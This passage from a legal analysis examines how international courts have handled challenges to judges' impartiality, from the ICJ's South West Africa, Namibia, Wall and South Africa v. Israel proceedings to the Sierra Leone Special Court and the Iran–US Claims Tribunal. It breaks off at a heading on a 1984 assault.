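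On 18 July 1966, the Court held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the subject of their claim, so it never ruled on apartheid. The judges split 7–7, and Spender's casting vote decided the case for South Africa. Six of the seven judges on the winning side had been in the minority in 1962. Only four of the eight judges in the 1962 majority voted in 1966, because the others had died, fallen ill or reached the end of their terms.

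Both decisions about the bench mattered because the vote was so close. If Zafrulla had sat and voted for Ethiopia and Liberia, they would have won 8–7. If the Court had excluded Padilla Nervo, who voted for them, South Africa would have won 7–6 without needing a casting vote. Nobody can know how Zafrulla would have voted, but he had joined the majority in the Court's 1955 and 1956 opinions, which accepted that the UN could supervise the territory.

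The public learned of the private talks within two weeks. *The World Court's Decision on South-West Africa* (Inman, Carey and Hynning, 1966) records a lawyers' meeting in August at which the moderator read out a newspaper report. In the report, Zafrulla said he had not taken part because the President had asked him not to. Guinea's delegate told the UN General Assembly that Spender had improperly disqualified Zafrulla, and accused Spender of the "attempted murder" of the Court.

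Higgins (1966) wrote *South West Africa* decades before she became a judge at the International Court of Justice. She considered the outcry over the casting vote largely beside the point, since any court may end up with an even number of judges and needs a way to break ties. She worried more about the Court's standing. In that autumn's elections, she wrote, most of the General Assembly was determined not to elect white judges from the Commonwealth. A UN budget committee also refused the Court an extra $72,500, by 40 votes to 27.

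### Namibia: three objections and no judge ad hoc

In October 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate over. South Africa stayed, and in July 1970 the Security Council asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences South Africa's presence had for other states. The Court's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), an advisory opinion, found the presence illegal. Zafrulla was now President of the Court, and his own country was among those that argued before it.

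South Africa objected to Zafrulla, to Padilla Nervo and to Platon Morozov of the Soviet Union, because all three had dealt with South West Africa at the UN on behalf of their governments. The Court ruled on each judge in a separate order on 26 January 1971:

1. The three judges stayed out of the first vote, and the other twelve members of the International Court of Justice unanimously cleared Zafrulla.
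2. Zafrulla then returned to preside over the second vote, and thirteen judges unanimously cleared Padilla Nervo in the International Court of Justice's *Order No. 2 of 26 January 1971* (1971).
3. Both men took part in the third vote, in which the International Court of Justice cleared Morozov by ten votes to four.

At least eight of the other twelve judges supported Morozov, so he would have had a majority without the two newly cleared judges. But the procedure let those two rule on an objection much like the one they had just faced. The Court could have avoided this by keeping all three out until it had decided every objection.

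The judges explained their ruling in the June advisory opinion. They saw no reason to depart from the 1965 decision on Padilla Nervo, and held that representing a government at the UN did not count as taking part in the case under Article 17. Only three of the fourteen judges who voted in 1965 were among the thirteen who cleared him in 1971. The 1965 decision had become a settled precedent, although it was made by a bare majority that never published its reasons.

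Morozov's position was more difficult. In 1968 he had helped to draft a Security Council resolution about the trial of thirty-seven South West Africans in Pretoria. Its preamble took account of the General Assembly's decision to end the mandate, and the Court now had to consider whether that decision was valid. The majority replied that judges had previously sat in cases about texts they had helped to write. The comparison is weak if the text was a treaty, because the drafters of a treaty usually don't know who will later disagree over it, whereas Morozov had worked on a resolution directed at South Africa in the dispute now before him.

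Charles Onyeama of Nigeria was one of the four who voted against Morozov's participation. Onyeama (1971), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Onyeama*, agreed that South Africa's presence was illegal, so sympathy for South Africa's cause does not explain his vote. He read the words "or in any other capacity" in Article 17 as wide enough to cover UN delegates, and he thought the Court should look at what each delegate had done instead of applying a general rule. The 1968 resolution was in the file that the UN had sent to help the judges. Onyeama had joined the unanimous votes for Zafrulla and Padilla Nervo, so his approach would not have excluded every former delegate.

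South Africa also asked for a judge ad hoc. On 29 January the International Court of Justice refused by ten votes to five. The majority held that the question was not "actually pending between two or more States", as the rules required. They reasoned that the Security Council was asking for advice about its own decisions, and that a sharp disagreement between South Africa and the UN did not turn that request into a dispute. South Africa's lawyer had weakened his side's case by conceding that the question itself was not a dispute, although the answer would depend on disputed issues.

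Onyeama and Hardy Dillard, the American judge, accepted that South Africa had no right to a judge ad hoc. They argued that the Court could still allow one, because Article 68 of the Statute lets it apply rules from ordinary cases where it finds them suitable. Onyeama thought it should have done so, since the purpose of the request was to remove South Africa from the territory. Three other judges dissented but did not give their reasons at that stage.

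The ten judges who voted to deny South Africa a judge of its own can be identified because all five dissenters signed declarations. The ten included Zafrulla, Padilla Nervo and Morozov, to whom South Africa had objected. Without these three, the vote would still have gone against South Africa, by 7–5. The Court eventually found South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal by thirteen votes to two, so allowing South Africa a judge would not have endangered that result and would have removed one of its complaints.

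### The Wall and the interview with Judge Elaraby

In December 2003 the General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences of Israel's wall. Israel wrote to the Court on 31 December to object to an unnamed judge, and named him in a confidential letter two weeks later. He was Nabil Elaraby of Egypt. The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004) sets out Israel's grounds:

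- He had represented Egypt in the same emergency session of the General Assembly that later requested the opinion.
- He had twice been the chief legal adviser of the Egyptian foreign ministry, and had advised Egypt's delegation at the Camp David peace conference in 1978.
- He had worked on proposals for autonomy in the West Bank and Gaza after the 1979 peace treaty.
- He had given his views on Israel to an Egyptian newspaper in August 2001.

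Israel called Judge Elaraby "an advocate for a cause that is in contention in this case". The wording resembles one of the grounds for automatic disqualification in *Furundžija*, that the judge shares a cause with one side.

The Court decided by thirteen votes to one that Elaraby could sit. It reasoned that he had acted as a diplomat, mostly many years before anyone raised the question of the wall, and that the emergency session took up that question only after he stopped representing Egypt there. In the interview he had "expressed no opinion on the question put in the present case". The Court therefore concluded that he had not "previously taken part" in the case in any capacity.

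Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, cast the only vote against. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Buergenthal* (2004), he accepted the majority's argument about Elaraby's government work, because a diplomat on instructions expresses his government's views and not his own, though he could imagine exceptions. He treated the interview differently because Elaraby gave it after leaving government service and so spoke for himself. Elaraby won his seat on the Court two months after the interview.

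In the interview, Elaraby said that Israel was occupying Palestinian territory and that the occupation "itself is against international law". He described Israel's recent practice of calling the territories "disputed" as an attempt to confuse the issues. He said the parties could negotiate security but not Israel's withdrawal.

Buergenthal conceded that Elaraby had said nothing about the wall. But he argued that the Court could not assess the wall without considering the wider conflict and deciding which side's claims were credible, and Elaraby had already dismissed some of Israel's. He read Article 17 as listing only the worst conflicts of interest. In his view, every court has an implied duty to ask whether a judge seems to have prejudged an issue, even if its statute doesn't mention that duty. He called the majority's reading of the article the "most formalistic and narrow construction"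 imaginable. He also stressed that he did not doubt the integrity of Elaraby, a good friend.

Elaraby had called the occupation itself unlawful, and his remarks about confusing the issues concerned the good faith of one side's arguments. A reasonable Israeli reader would have doubted that he could hear those arguments afresh. The majority could have answered that many governments shared his opinion and that the General Assembly's own question described the territory as occupied, but his statements went further than that. The majority never addressed the doubt. They listed Article 24 among the provisions they had considered but reasoned only from Article 17, so they did not explain why the interview was not a "special reason" to step aside.

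According to *Judicial Independence in The Hague and Freetown* (2008), a newspaper reported in February 2004, after the ruling, that Elaraby had given a second interview and called Israel's arguments in the case groundless. Elaraby denied giving the interview, and the Court did not pursue the matter. In July the Court advised by fourteen votes to one that the wall was illegal, so Elaraby's vote was not decisive. Buergenthal was again the only dissenter.

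### Can a diplomat's views be separated from a judge's?

| Year | Judge | Earlier work for a government | Vote to let the judge sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Padilla Nervo | Mexican foreign minister and UN delegate | 8–6 |
| 1971 | Zafrulla Khan | Pakistani foreign minister and UN delegate | 12–0 |
| 1971 | Padilla Nervo | as above | 13–0 |
| 1971 | Morozov | Soviet UN delegate who helped draft a resolution | 10–4 |
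| 2004 | Elaraby | Egyptian legal adviser and UN delegate | 13–1 |

The Court's main reason for these results is that diplomats speak for governments and so do not commit themselves personally. There is also a practical argument for this view, because if past service as a delegate were enough to exclude a judge, states could remove the judges they feared and leave the rest. Hernández found that every judge sitting in 2012 had done some work for a government, and the bench of the 1960s was no different. *'There was an elephant in the court room'* (2017), a later article by Kattan, notes that Philip Jessup, Wellington Koo and André Gros had also been delegates to the UN. South Africa nevertheless challenged only Padilla Nervo.

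Gerald Fitzmaurice's career offers some evidence that a judge need not keep the views he held as an official. In 1955, as legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, he concluded that a former League member could sue South Africa over the mandate. As a judge, he voted against Ethiopia and Liberia in both 1962 and 1966. But Kattan reports that Fitzmaurice opposed the Court's advisory opinions on the territory while in government and dissented as a judge in 1962 and 1971. His opinion on a specific legal point changed, but his general attitude seems to have lasted, and a state that objects to a judge is usually worried about that attitude.

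Spender had been Australia's foreign minister and had represented it at the UN, where in 1955 he proposed deleting the right of self-determination from a draft human rights treaty. Kattan argues in the 2017 article that Spender wanted to avoid ruling on South West Africa because he believed the case would turn self-determination into law and unite African and Asian states with the Soviet Union against the West. This motive is hard to prove, and six other judges reached the same result. But if Kattan is right, Spender personally believed in the policy he had defended for Australia.

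The distinction is also weakest for the most senior officials. A junior delegate may read out a speech written by someone in the capital, but foreign ministers, as Zafrulla and Padilla Nervo had both been, help write delegates' instructions. A chief legal adviser like Elaraby tells the minister what the law is.

Article 17 excludes anyone who has acted as counsel or advocate in the case, even though lawyers, like diplomats, speak on instructions and often don't believe every argument they make. So speaking for someone else can't be what excuses a former diplomat. The difference must be that a lawyer worked on the case itself, whereas a diplomat dealt with the wider dispute.

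Whether a former diplomat can sit depends on how narrowly the Court defines "the case". In 2004 it looked only at the exact question from the General Assembly, which hardly anyone could have discussed before the wall existed. A definition that covered the whole Arab–Israeli conflict would be too broad, because it would exclude almost any diplomat from the region. A better test would be whether the judge had taken a position on a point the Court would need to decide. This would count against Morozov because of the 1968 resolution and against Elaraby because of the interview, but it would not exclude someone merely for having held a post. Onyeama's approach comes close to this test, and it requires harder judgements from the Court than a flat rule about diplomats would.

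### The Robertson decision in Sierra Leone

Six weeks after the ruling on Elaraby, the Special Court for Sierra Leone excluded a judge for what he had published. The UN and Sierra Leone had set up the court to try people for atrocities in the country's civil war. The court's president, Geoffrey Robertson, sat in its appeals chamber. His book *Crimes Against Humanity* (2002) had discussed at some length the crimes of the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel group. Issa Sesay, an alleged leader of the group, was awaiting trial and asked the court to disqualify Robertson.

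The other appeal judges decided the request without Robertson on 13 March 2004. They asked whether a reasonable person who read the passages would fear that he was not impartial, and they excluded him. The exclusion covered pending motions by alleged members of the group and any later appeals in cases about the group. He could still hear appeals in other cases. Sesay's lawyers then tried to keep him out of plenary meetings, where all the judges adopt the court's rules, but the appeal judges refused.

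*Judicial Independence in The Hague and Freetown* compares the two rulings. Robertson's book did not settle whether Sesay had committed any particular crime, just as Elaraby's interview did not settle whether the wall was lawful. But each had taken a position that mattered to the case. Robertson thought Sesay's group had committed widespread crimes, and Elaraby thought Israel's presence in the territory was illegal. The article criticizes the ruling on Elaraby for applying a looser standard than other courts were adopting.

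The two courts had some reason to differ. Sesay faced prison, and a defendant has a stronger claim to an impartial judge than a government has in advisory proceedings. The Special Court's rules also let a party seek a judge's disqualification by applying directly to that judge's chamber. But neither difference explains why the judges in The Hague did not consider how the interview would look to an outsider.

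A strict rule on publications also has drawbacks. Many international judges are professors who have written about most of the subjects that reach them, and the article accepts that excluding them for general legal opinions could be excessive. Robertson had written about the actions of an armed group whose members were about to stand trial. A textbook chapter on the definition of war crimes would have been a much smaller problem.

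### Judges who withdraw unprompted

At the International Court of Justice, judges usually withdraw without any public objection. Bruno Simma, who had voted to let Elaraby sit, stayed out of Liechtenstein's case against Germany, his own country. Abraham stayed out of Djibouti's case against France, Joan Donoghue out of two of Iran's cases against the United States, and Kirill Gevorgian out of Ukraine's case against Russia. Brower and Lando list these withdrawals but give no reasons for them.

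Their careers may explain why they recused themselves. Abraham, Donoghue and Gevorgian had all held senior legal posts in their countries' foreign ministries, and may have worked on the disputes while there. Simma was a professor, but he had argued for Germany before the Court in an earlier case. If government work was the reason, these judges held themselves to a stricter standard than the Court has imposed on anyone. That would make some sense, because their own states were parties, unlike Mexico in South West Africa in 1965 or Egypt in the Wall proceedings in 2004.

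When a judge withdraws from a case against their own country, that country also loses little, because it can appoint a judge ad hoc instead. Germany, France and Russia each chose a former member of the Court. Nobody replaces a judge from a third country who withdraws, so the bench shrinks. Zafrulla's absence left fourteen judges to decide on South West Africa, which made the 7–7 split possible.

Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a judge acted alone. If Zafrulla had not spoken to a newspaper and Spender had not left a manuscript, Zafrulla's absence might look as voluntary as Simma's. Outsiders also never learn of judges who considered withdrawing but stayed, or of Presidents who advised them to stay.

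In 1967 the Court asked Fitzmaurice, Gros and Fouad Ammoun to examine when a judge should refrain from taking part in a case, but Kattan reports that it has never published their findings. Critics who called for the removal of Judge Julia Sebutinde from South Africa's case against Israel therefore had only a handful of reasoned rulings to compare her situation with, all in favour of the challenged judge.

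Some secrecy is reasonable, for instance when a judge is ill or would have to reveal confidential advice. But a short statement that a judge "advised a party on this dispute" would not reveal the advice.

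## South Africa v. Israel

South Africa filed the case on 29 December 2023, accusing Israel of breaching the Genocide Convention in Gaza. Israel had ratified the convention, including the article that sends disputes about genocide to the Court, so South Africa did not need Israel's separate consent to sue. South Africa also requested provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the rights at stake until the final judgment. The judges heard both sides on 11 and 12 January 2024 and ruled on the request on 26 January. Both states had appointed a judge by then, but most of the later complaints were about elected judges from other countries.

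### Two judges ad hoc, then one

The International Court of Justice explained in its *Order of 26 January 2024* (2024) that none of its elected judges was a national of South Africa or Israel, so each state could choose a judge ad hoc under Article 31. South Africa chose Dikgang Moseneke, a retired senior judge, and Israel chose Aharon Barak, a former president of its Supreme Court. They joined the fifteen elected judges on a bench of seventeen.

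In February 2024 Dire Tladi, a South African, joined the Court as an elected judge. Because South Africa now had a national judge, it lost its right to a judge ad hoc, while Israel kept Barak. Both Tladi and Barak sat when the Court ruled in May on South Africa's *Request for the Modification of the Order of 28 March 2024* (2024), with Barak as the only judge ad hoc. Barak resigned that June, and Israel replaced him with Ron Shapira, a law professor.

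Each side still had one judge connected to it, but the new arrangement was slightly better for Israel. The UN had elected Tladi before South Africa filed the case, whereas Israel could choose its judge after reading the accusations. A full bench now also had sixteen members, so its vote could split evenly.

### The votes of 26 January 2024

South Africa asked for nine measures, starting with an immediate suspension of Israel's military operations in Gaza. The Court ordered six measures, but not the suspension. It found that the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible and faced a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm, but it did not decide whether Israel had committed genocide.

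| What Israel had to do | Result | Moseneke | Barak | Sebutinde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts | 15–2 | for | against | against |
| Ensure that its military commits no such acts | 15–2 | for | against | against |
| Prevent and punish public incitement to genocide | 16–1 | for | for | against |
| Enable basic services and humanitarian aid | 16–1 | for | for | against |
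| Preserve evidence | 15–2 | for | against | against |
| Report to the Court within a month | 15–2 | for | against | against |

Moseneke always voted for South Africa, which had appointed him, but so did fourteen of the fifteen elected judges. His votes are therefore almost no evidence of loyalty. He did not dissent from the Court's refusal to suspend the military operations, or even write an opinion about it.

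Barak opposed four measures that nearly every other judge supported, as one would expect from the studies of judges ad hoc. A study that recorded one overall vote per judge would count him as a supporter of Israel and miss his two votes against it, on incitement and aid. Israel could say that it was already acting on both. The Court noted Israel's statement that it had taken steps to ease conditions in Gaza, and the Israeli attorney general's statement that the authorities were examining possible cases of incitement. But Barak opposed the measures on preserving evidence and writing a report, which were not very demanding, so he was not simply accepting whatever burdened Israel least.

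Julia Sebutinde, an elected judge from Uganda, voted against all six provisional measures. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs noted in *Why one ICJ judge voted against every approved provisional measure* (2024) that she opposed more of them than Israel's own appointee. Her dissent, quoted in Al Jazeera's *Why ICJ Judge Sebutinde faces calls to quit from Israel genocide case*, called the dispute "essentially and historically a political one" that a court could not settle. She also thought South Africa had not shown the intent that genocide requires. According to The Wire's *ICJ Says Israel Must Comply With Genocide Convention*, she thought it unrealistic to force Israel to stop fighting unilaterally, as she believed the first two measures would.

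The judge most favourable to Israel had no tie to either party, although anyone going by nationality would have predicted Barak. One such case doesn't refute the voting studies, because they report averages. But the system of judges ad hoc assumes that judges with no tie to either party have no strong preference between them, and Article 31 gives a state no way to balance an elected judge who does have one.

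Uganda's government did not share Sebutinde's position. It called her dissent "her own individual and independent opinion" and cited Article 2 of the Statute, which requires independent judges, according to Daily News' *Uganda distances itself from ICJ judge Julia Sebutinde over negative Palestine judgment* (2024). Adonia Ayebare, Uganda's ambassador to the UN, wrote in a post reproduced by Dawn that she did not represent Uganda's position on Palestine and had also voted against Uganda in its case with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If he was right about the earlier vote, she had been willing to go against her own country as a national judge. On this evidence she was independent of her government, but this does not establish whether she was impartial between Israel and South Africa.

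### Nawaf Salam's political career

Before joining the Court in February 2018, Salam was Lebanon's ambassador to the UN, where he argued for Palestinian rights. After the Elaraby ruling, Israel had little hope of excluding him for that alone. But according to Just Security, he also remained a political figure in Lebanon while serving as a judge. Every year from 2019 to 2022, he had the second-most support among Lebanese members of parliament to form a government, although he never declared himself a candidate. He published a book of essays on Lebanon's political future in 2021 and reportedly discussed running for parliament in 2022.

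Salam became President of the Court in February 2024. On 13 January 2025 a large majority of Lebanon's parliament backed him for prime minister. He resigned from the Court the next day, and that same day he publicly called Israel an "enemy". No sitting President had left to lead a government before.

Just Security argues that Salam probably broke Article 16, which bars judges from exercising any political function. It cites Philippe Couvreur, a former registrar of the Court, who thought judges should take no active or direct part in national politics. The text better fits a narrower reading that covers only people who hold a post, since it is odd to say that someone without an office exercises its functions. The argument under Article 24 is stronger, because politicians repeatedly proposed Salam as prime minister of Lebanon, which regards Israel as an enemy state, and this was arguably a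 "special reason" for him not to sit in a case against Israel.

The evidence that politics influenced his judging is weak. After the Court's second order in the case, Hezbollah supporters accused him of siding with Israel. He attached a declaration to the next order, interpreting it as requiring a ceasefire. Just Security suggests he may have been responding to the pressure, but he could equally have had legal reasons. He made his remark about an enemy after his nomination, when he was already speaking as a Lebanese politician. In January 2024 he voted with thirteen other elected judges, so his absence would not have changed any result.

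However, Salam's influence went beyond his vote. Presidents play a central part in drafting the Court's decisions, and Salam presided when it issued its second and third orders. Israel never formally challenged him. A confidential objection would have gone to Salam himself, and the Court had never upheld one. Just Security recommends that the Court bar judges from positioning themselves in national politics, even unofficially. Such a rule would have required Salam to choose between the Court and Lebanese politics in 2019.

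### Julia Sebutinde's reported remarks

Sebutinde's colleagues elected her Vice-President on 6 February 2024 (International Court of Justice, 2024), eleven days after her lone dissent. They evidently did not see the dissent as a reason to keep her from high office. She briefly acted as President after Salam left.

On 10 August 2025 she spoke at Watoto Church in Kampala. The Ugandan newspaper *Daily Monitor* reported her saying that God was "counting on me to stand on the side of Israel". She reportedly added that the whole world, including her own country, had been against Israel, and that events in the Middle East were signs of the "End Times". In the same speech, according to Middle East Eye's *ICJ vice-president* (2025), she said that on the morning of the vice-presidential election she had been lying in bed worrying about criticism of her stance on Israel when God called her a "coward"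 and told her to wake up.

In Verfassungsblog's *From One ICJ to Another* (2025), Juliette McIntyre, a law lecturer at the University of South Australia, argues that Sebutinde had declared in advance that she would vote for one party because of her religion. McIntyre does not object to the dissent itself, which may even be a sign of independent thinking. Sebutinde might have meant that it took courage to defend a legal conclusion she had already reached. That reading is possible but strained, because the reported sentence is about standing with a party and mentions no legal argument.

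Legal experts who spoke to Middle East Eye for *After recent comments, should Julia Sebutinde still serve on Israel cases* (2025) were also critical. Michael Becker, a law professor who used to work at the Court, said that religious conviction can properly inform a judge's sense of justice, but that judges must justify their decisions using recognized sources of law. Sergey Vasiliev, a scholar of international law, found it hard to see how a reasonable observer could still consider Sebutinde impartial.

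If the newspaper quoted Sebutinde accurately, there is more reason to doubt her impartiality than there was to doubt Elaraby's. Elaraby gave his interview before joining the Court and did not mention the wall, whereas Sebutinde was a sitting judge talking about a pending case. Other judges have withdrawn for weaker reasons. McIntyre recalls that Carl-August Fleischhauer, Rosalyn Higgins and Pieter Kooijmans all stayed out of a later stage of the genocide litigation between Bosnia and Yugoslavia because of views they had expressed on related matters.

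Sebutinde was also accused of plagiarism. An anonymous Palestinian researcher working on a book by the American scholar Norman Finkelstein alleged that she had copied at least 32% of her dissent to the July 2024 advisory opinion on Israel's occupation, partly from pro-Israel commentators. She declined to comment to Middle East Eye. Copying would raise doubts about her care and honesty, but would not by itself prove that she had decided the outcome in advance.

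### The International Commission of Jurists' letter

On 22 August 2025 the International Commission of Jurists (2025), a non-governmental organization of judges and lawyers, wrote to the Court's new President, Yuji Iwasawa, asking him to investigate the reported remarks and take remedial action if they proved accurate. It also wanted him to remove Sebutinde from the case immediately, pending the investigation.

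The Commission cited the judges' solemn declaration and several international codes of conduct. Under one of these codes, the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, judges should step aside if a reasonable observer might think they could not decide impartially. The Court has never adopted that test. Its Statute also doesn't let an outside organization request a recusal, so Iwasawa had no duty to rule on the letter. He could still use the information in it to raise the matter with her under Article 24.

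McIntyre thinks Sebutinde should step aside, yet she sees the letter as a possible threat to the Court's independence. In January 2024, people on the social network X urged others to email the judges and ask them to find for South Africa. Judges can easily ignore such emails, but a public demand from eminent lawyers is harder to dismiss and may create an expectation that the Court should comply. If the Court then removed Sebutinde, even for good reasons, observers might suspect that it had given in. McIntyre would accept the judges' vote either way, as long as they followed their own procedure.

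Her criticism is strongest against the request for immediate removal. The Commission acknowledged that the quotations were unconfirmed, but it wanted Sebutinde off the case before anyone had confirmed them. The Statute has no procedure for suspending a judge during an inquiry, so even a temporary removal would have looked like a verdict. The criticism is less convincing against the request for an investigation, because the Commission objected to remarks made outside the courtroom and left the decision to the Court. It could have written privately, but then the public would not have known that anyone had raised the matter.

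Pressure from governments is more worrying, since they elect the judges and may be parties to future cases. IMNA's *Iran Condemns ICJ Vice President's Pro-Israel Remarks as Breach of Judicial Ethics* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister condemned Sebutinde too. Uganda's public rebuke of her in 2024 may have been the most troubling, because her own government was reacting to how she had voted.

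Becker thought the Court might do best to do nothing, however inappropriate the remarks were, because removing a judge could invite bad-faith accusations against others. He also told Middle East Eye that he knew of no judge who had withdrawn under pressure from a President or a party. Zafrulla Khan's account of South West Africa describes such a withdrawal, so a President can act quietly. If Iwasawa did so here, there is no public record of it.

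The Court has not announced an investigation or a decision on Sebutinde's participation. Jamil (2025) notes in *A rogue state is backed only by rogues*, a hostile opinion column, that she was still sitting as Vice-President when the Court gave an advisory opinion on Israel's obligations in Gaza on 22 October 2025. The Commission had warned that her role in any proceedings about Israel would damage confidence in the Court, but it asked for her removal only from South Africa's case.

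### A judgment after 2029

South Africa filed its full written argument in October 2024. Israel's response was originally due in July 2025, but the Court extended the deadline twice, and Israel filed it on 12 March 2026, according to the South African Presidency (2026). JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa's genocide case* (2026) reports that South Africa wanted another round of written arguments, partly because Israel had objected to the Court's jurisdiction and to the admissibility of the case. Israel considered another round unnecessary but asked for as much time as South Africa received. On 21 May 2026 the Court gave South Africa until 22 November 2027 and Israel until 22 May 2029.

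Hearings come after that, so a very different bench will decide whether Israel committed genocide. At least nine of the fifteen elected judges who voted in January 2024 will have left by February 2027. Sebutinde's second nine-year term ends in February 2030, less than nine months after Israel's last deadline. If the hearings start after her term ends and she is no longer a judge, the court will never need to resolve the dispute over her removal.

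A committee of judges monitors whether Israel obeys the provisional measures. South Africa sent the committee a dossier on alleged violations on 25 August 2026, according to its foreign ministry's statement *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel's non-compliance* (DIRCO, 2026). The Court's internal rules keep national judges and judges ad hoc off such committees, so Tladi and Shapira can vote on the case but can't help monitor compliance. A small committee of neutral members seems better suited to that task.

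### Israel's objections to the judges elected in 2026

The UN elected five judges to the International Court of Justice on 3 November 2026, for terms from February 2027 to 2036, so they will probably hear the case. Xinhua's *5 jurists elected judges of Int'l Court of Justice* (2026) lists Dapo Akande of Britain, François Alabrune of France, Mahmoud Hmoud of Jordan, Rena Lee of Singapore and Phoebe Okowa of Kenya. Hmoud and Okowa were already on the Court, and Hmoud took Salam's seat in 2025. Israelnetz's *Israel beanstandet Richterwahl für den Internationalen Gerichtshof* (2026) reports that Israel doubts the neutrality of three of the five. Its UN ambassador, Danny Danon, pointed to the three judges' earlier involvement in proceedings against Israel.

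*'Troubling résumés'* (Eichner, 2026) describes connections of very different strength. Akande acted as counsel for Japan in proceedings about Israel's activities in the West Bank. A lawyer does not necessarily share a client's views, and Japan is not a party to the genocide case. Okowa advised Namibia in proceedings involving Israel, and Namibia has also sought to intervene in South Africa's case. If she advised on that intervention, Israel would have a serious argument under Article 17, but it would not if she advised only in separate proceedings, because the Court has defined "the case" narrowly.

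The objection to Hmoud is the strongest. He argued against Israel for Jordan in the Wall proceedings of 2004 and in the advisory proceedings on the occupation that ended in 2024. At a Security Council meeting on 30 October 2023, he accused Israel of "ethnic cleansing" and "war crimes". These charges differ legally from genocide, and he was speaking for Jordan, so even Buergenthal, who would have excluded Elaraby over an interview given in a personal capacity, might have let Hmoud sit. But Hmoud was talking about the war in Gaza two months before South Africa sued Israel over it, whereas Elaraby gave his interview before the wall existed.

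None of this affected the election. EJIL: Talk! reports that Hmoud won 106 votes in the General Assembly and ten in the Security Council, enough in both to win a seat in the first round. Israel can still write confidentially to the Court's President about any of the new judges. If it objects to Hmoud, the Court will have to decide whether the accusations he made as a diplomat about the same war count as taking part in the case or, if not, are a "special reason" for him to step aside.

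## The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

In 1981 Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle financial claims between them. Each state appoints a third of the members. An outsider rules on objections to members, whereas at the International Court of Justice the other judges do. The tribunal kept working even though Iran tried to dismiss one of its neutral members and two Iranian members later assaulted him. By 2018 it had issued more than 800 reasoned decisions, according to *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal’s Jurisprudence*.

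### The 1981 design

The tribunal grew out of the hostage crisis. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held 52 Americans for 444 days, and President Carter froze Iran's assets. In *Perspectives on the Iran-US Claims Tribunal after 40 Years*, Charles Brower, a longtime American member of the tribunal, told Boza that the two sides negotiated through Algeria and never met face to face. He said that under the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981, the United States got its hostages back, Iran got its money back, and some 300 or more lawsuits against Iran moved from American courts to the new tribunal.

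Each government names three members, and those six choose three more from other countries. If they cannot agree, an appointing authority fills the seat. The chief justice of the Netherlands held that role in the early years, as Mosk, an American member until 1984, explains in *The Role of Party-Appointed Arbitrators in International Arbitration* (1988). Most cases go to one of three chambers, each with an Iranian member, an American member and a neutral chair. All nine members sit together for disputes between the two governments.

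The rules, adapted from a standard set written by a UN commission on trade law, hold all nine members to the same standard. They deal with conflicts in four steps:

1. Members disclose anything likely to raise "justifiable doubts" about their impartiality or independence.
2. A party that has such doubts files a challenge within fifteen days of learning the facts.
3. The member may step down, or the other side may accept the challenge, without conceding that the complaint was valid.
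4. If neither happens, the appointing authority decides.

A private claimant can challenge a member only over a conflict in its own case, and only the two governments can argue that a member is unfit to serve at all. If a member drops out of one chamber case, the President transfers the case to another chamber, so no substitute is needed. The governments also agreed that their appointees could discuss procedure and the choice of neutral members with them, but not the merits of a case.

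The Accords set aside $1 billion of Iran's assets in a security account to pay awards to Americans. Iran had to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iranian winners had no such fund and occasionally had to enforce their awards in American courts.

### Why the neutral chair usually decides

An award needs a majority, so when the two national members of a chamber disagree, neither can win without the chair. They can outvote the chair only if they agree with each other. In the full tribunal, if the six national members split evenly, a side needs two of the three neutral members, so no single neutral member controls the result.

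The chair of a chamber still needs another member to sign an award. Suppose a company claims $10 million. The American member would award all of it, the Iranian member nothing and the chair $4 million. The American member will probably sign the chair's award, because the alternative might be a smaller award or none. But the Iranian member could offer to sign an award of $1 million instead. Both national members therefore have a reason to move towards the chair's figure, and the chair has a reason to compromise with whichever of them will sign.

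Mosk reports that Iranian members joined awards against Iran infrequently, and generally did so only when the sum was far below the claim. That fits this kind of bargaining, but the deliberations are secret, and the Iranian members may have thought the smaller sums were correct.

Mosk also objected to what he called multiple majorities. For example, a chair could side with the American member on whether Iran was liable and with the Iranian member on how much it owed. Mosk thought this often gave the chair decisive power, because the chair did not have to accept either colleague's whole position.

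National members therefore had good reason to try to win over the chair. Brower thought few people would be comfortable saying no to Iran year after year, and that close questions about evidence or damages gave neutral members a chance to give way. George Aldrich, another American member, suspected that the neutral chair José María Ruda left early because of verbal and psychological abuse from the Iranian side.

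The choice of chair may have made a large difference. The American side won 77% of the 78 decisions made under Gunnar Lagergren, the first President, but only 33% of the 43 under Bengt Broms of Finland. Brice Clagett, writing from the claimants' perspective, complained that Iran had chosen its candidates for the neutral seats skilfully.

But these percentages are a poor measure of bias. Many early decisions only confirmed that the tribunal could hear a claim, and the study counts those as American wins. Of Broms's 29 decisions for Iran, 19 were unanimous, so the American member agreed with them. Each chamber had several chairs over the years, and the differences between chambers were also modest. The American side won 63% of decisions in Chamber One, 58% in Chamber Two and 66% in Chamber Three.

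### Iran's attempt to dismiss Nils Mangård

Mangård, a Swedish judge, chaired Chamber Three. Around the start of 1982 Iran declared him disqualified for an alleged lack of neutrality. It claimed the power to do this without a ruling from anyone else.

On 15 January 1982, the tribunal's members considered whether Iran's declaration counted as a challenge under the rules (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, *Re Judge N. Mangård*, 1982). The dispute then went to the appointing authority, J. Moons, chief justice of the Netherlands (Seifi, *The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*, 1990). Moons gave his decision on 5 March (Appointing Authority, *Re Judge N. Mangård*, 1982). Mangård kept his seat and was still sitting two years later.

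The dispute was mainly about who had the power to remove him, and much less about whether he was biased. If a government could remove a neutral member by announcing that it had lost confidence in him, every neutral member would need both governments' continuing approval. A chair who had just ruled against Iran might be removed before the next case. The rules instead required a state to give grounds for justifiable doubts and persuade someone outside the tribunal.

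### The assault of September 1984

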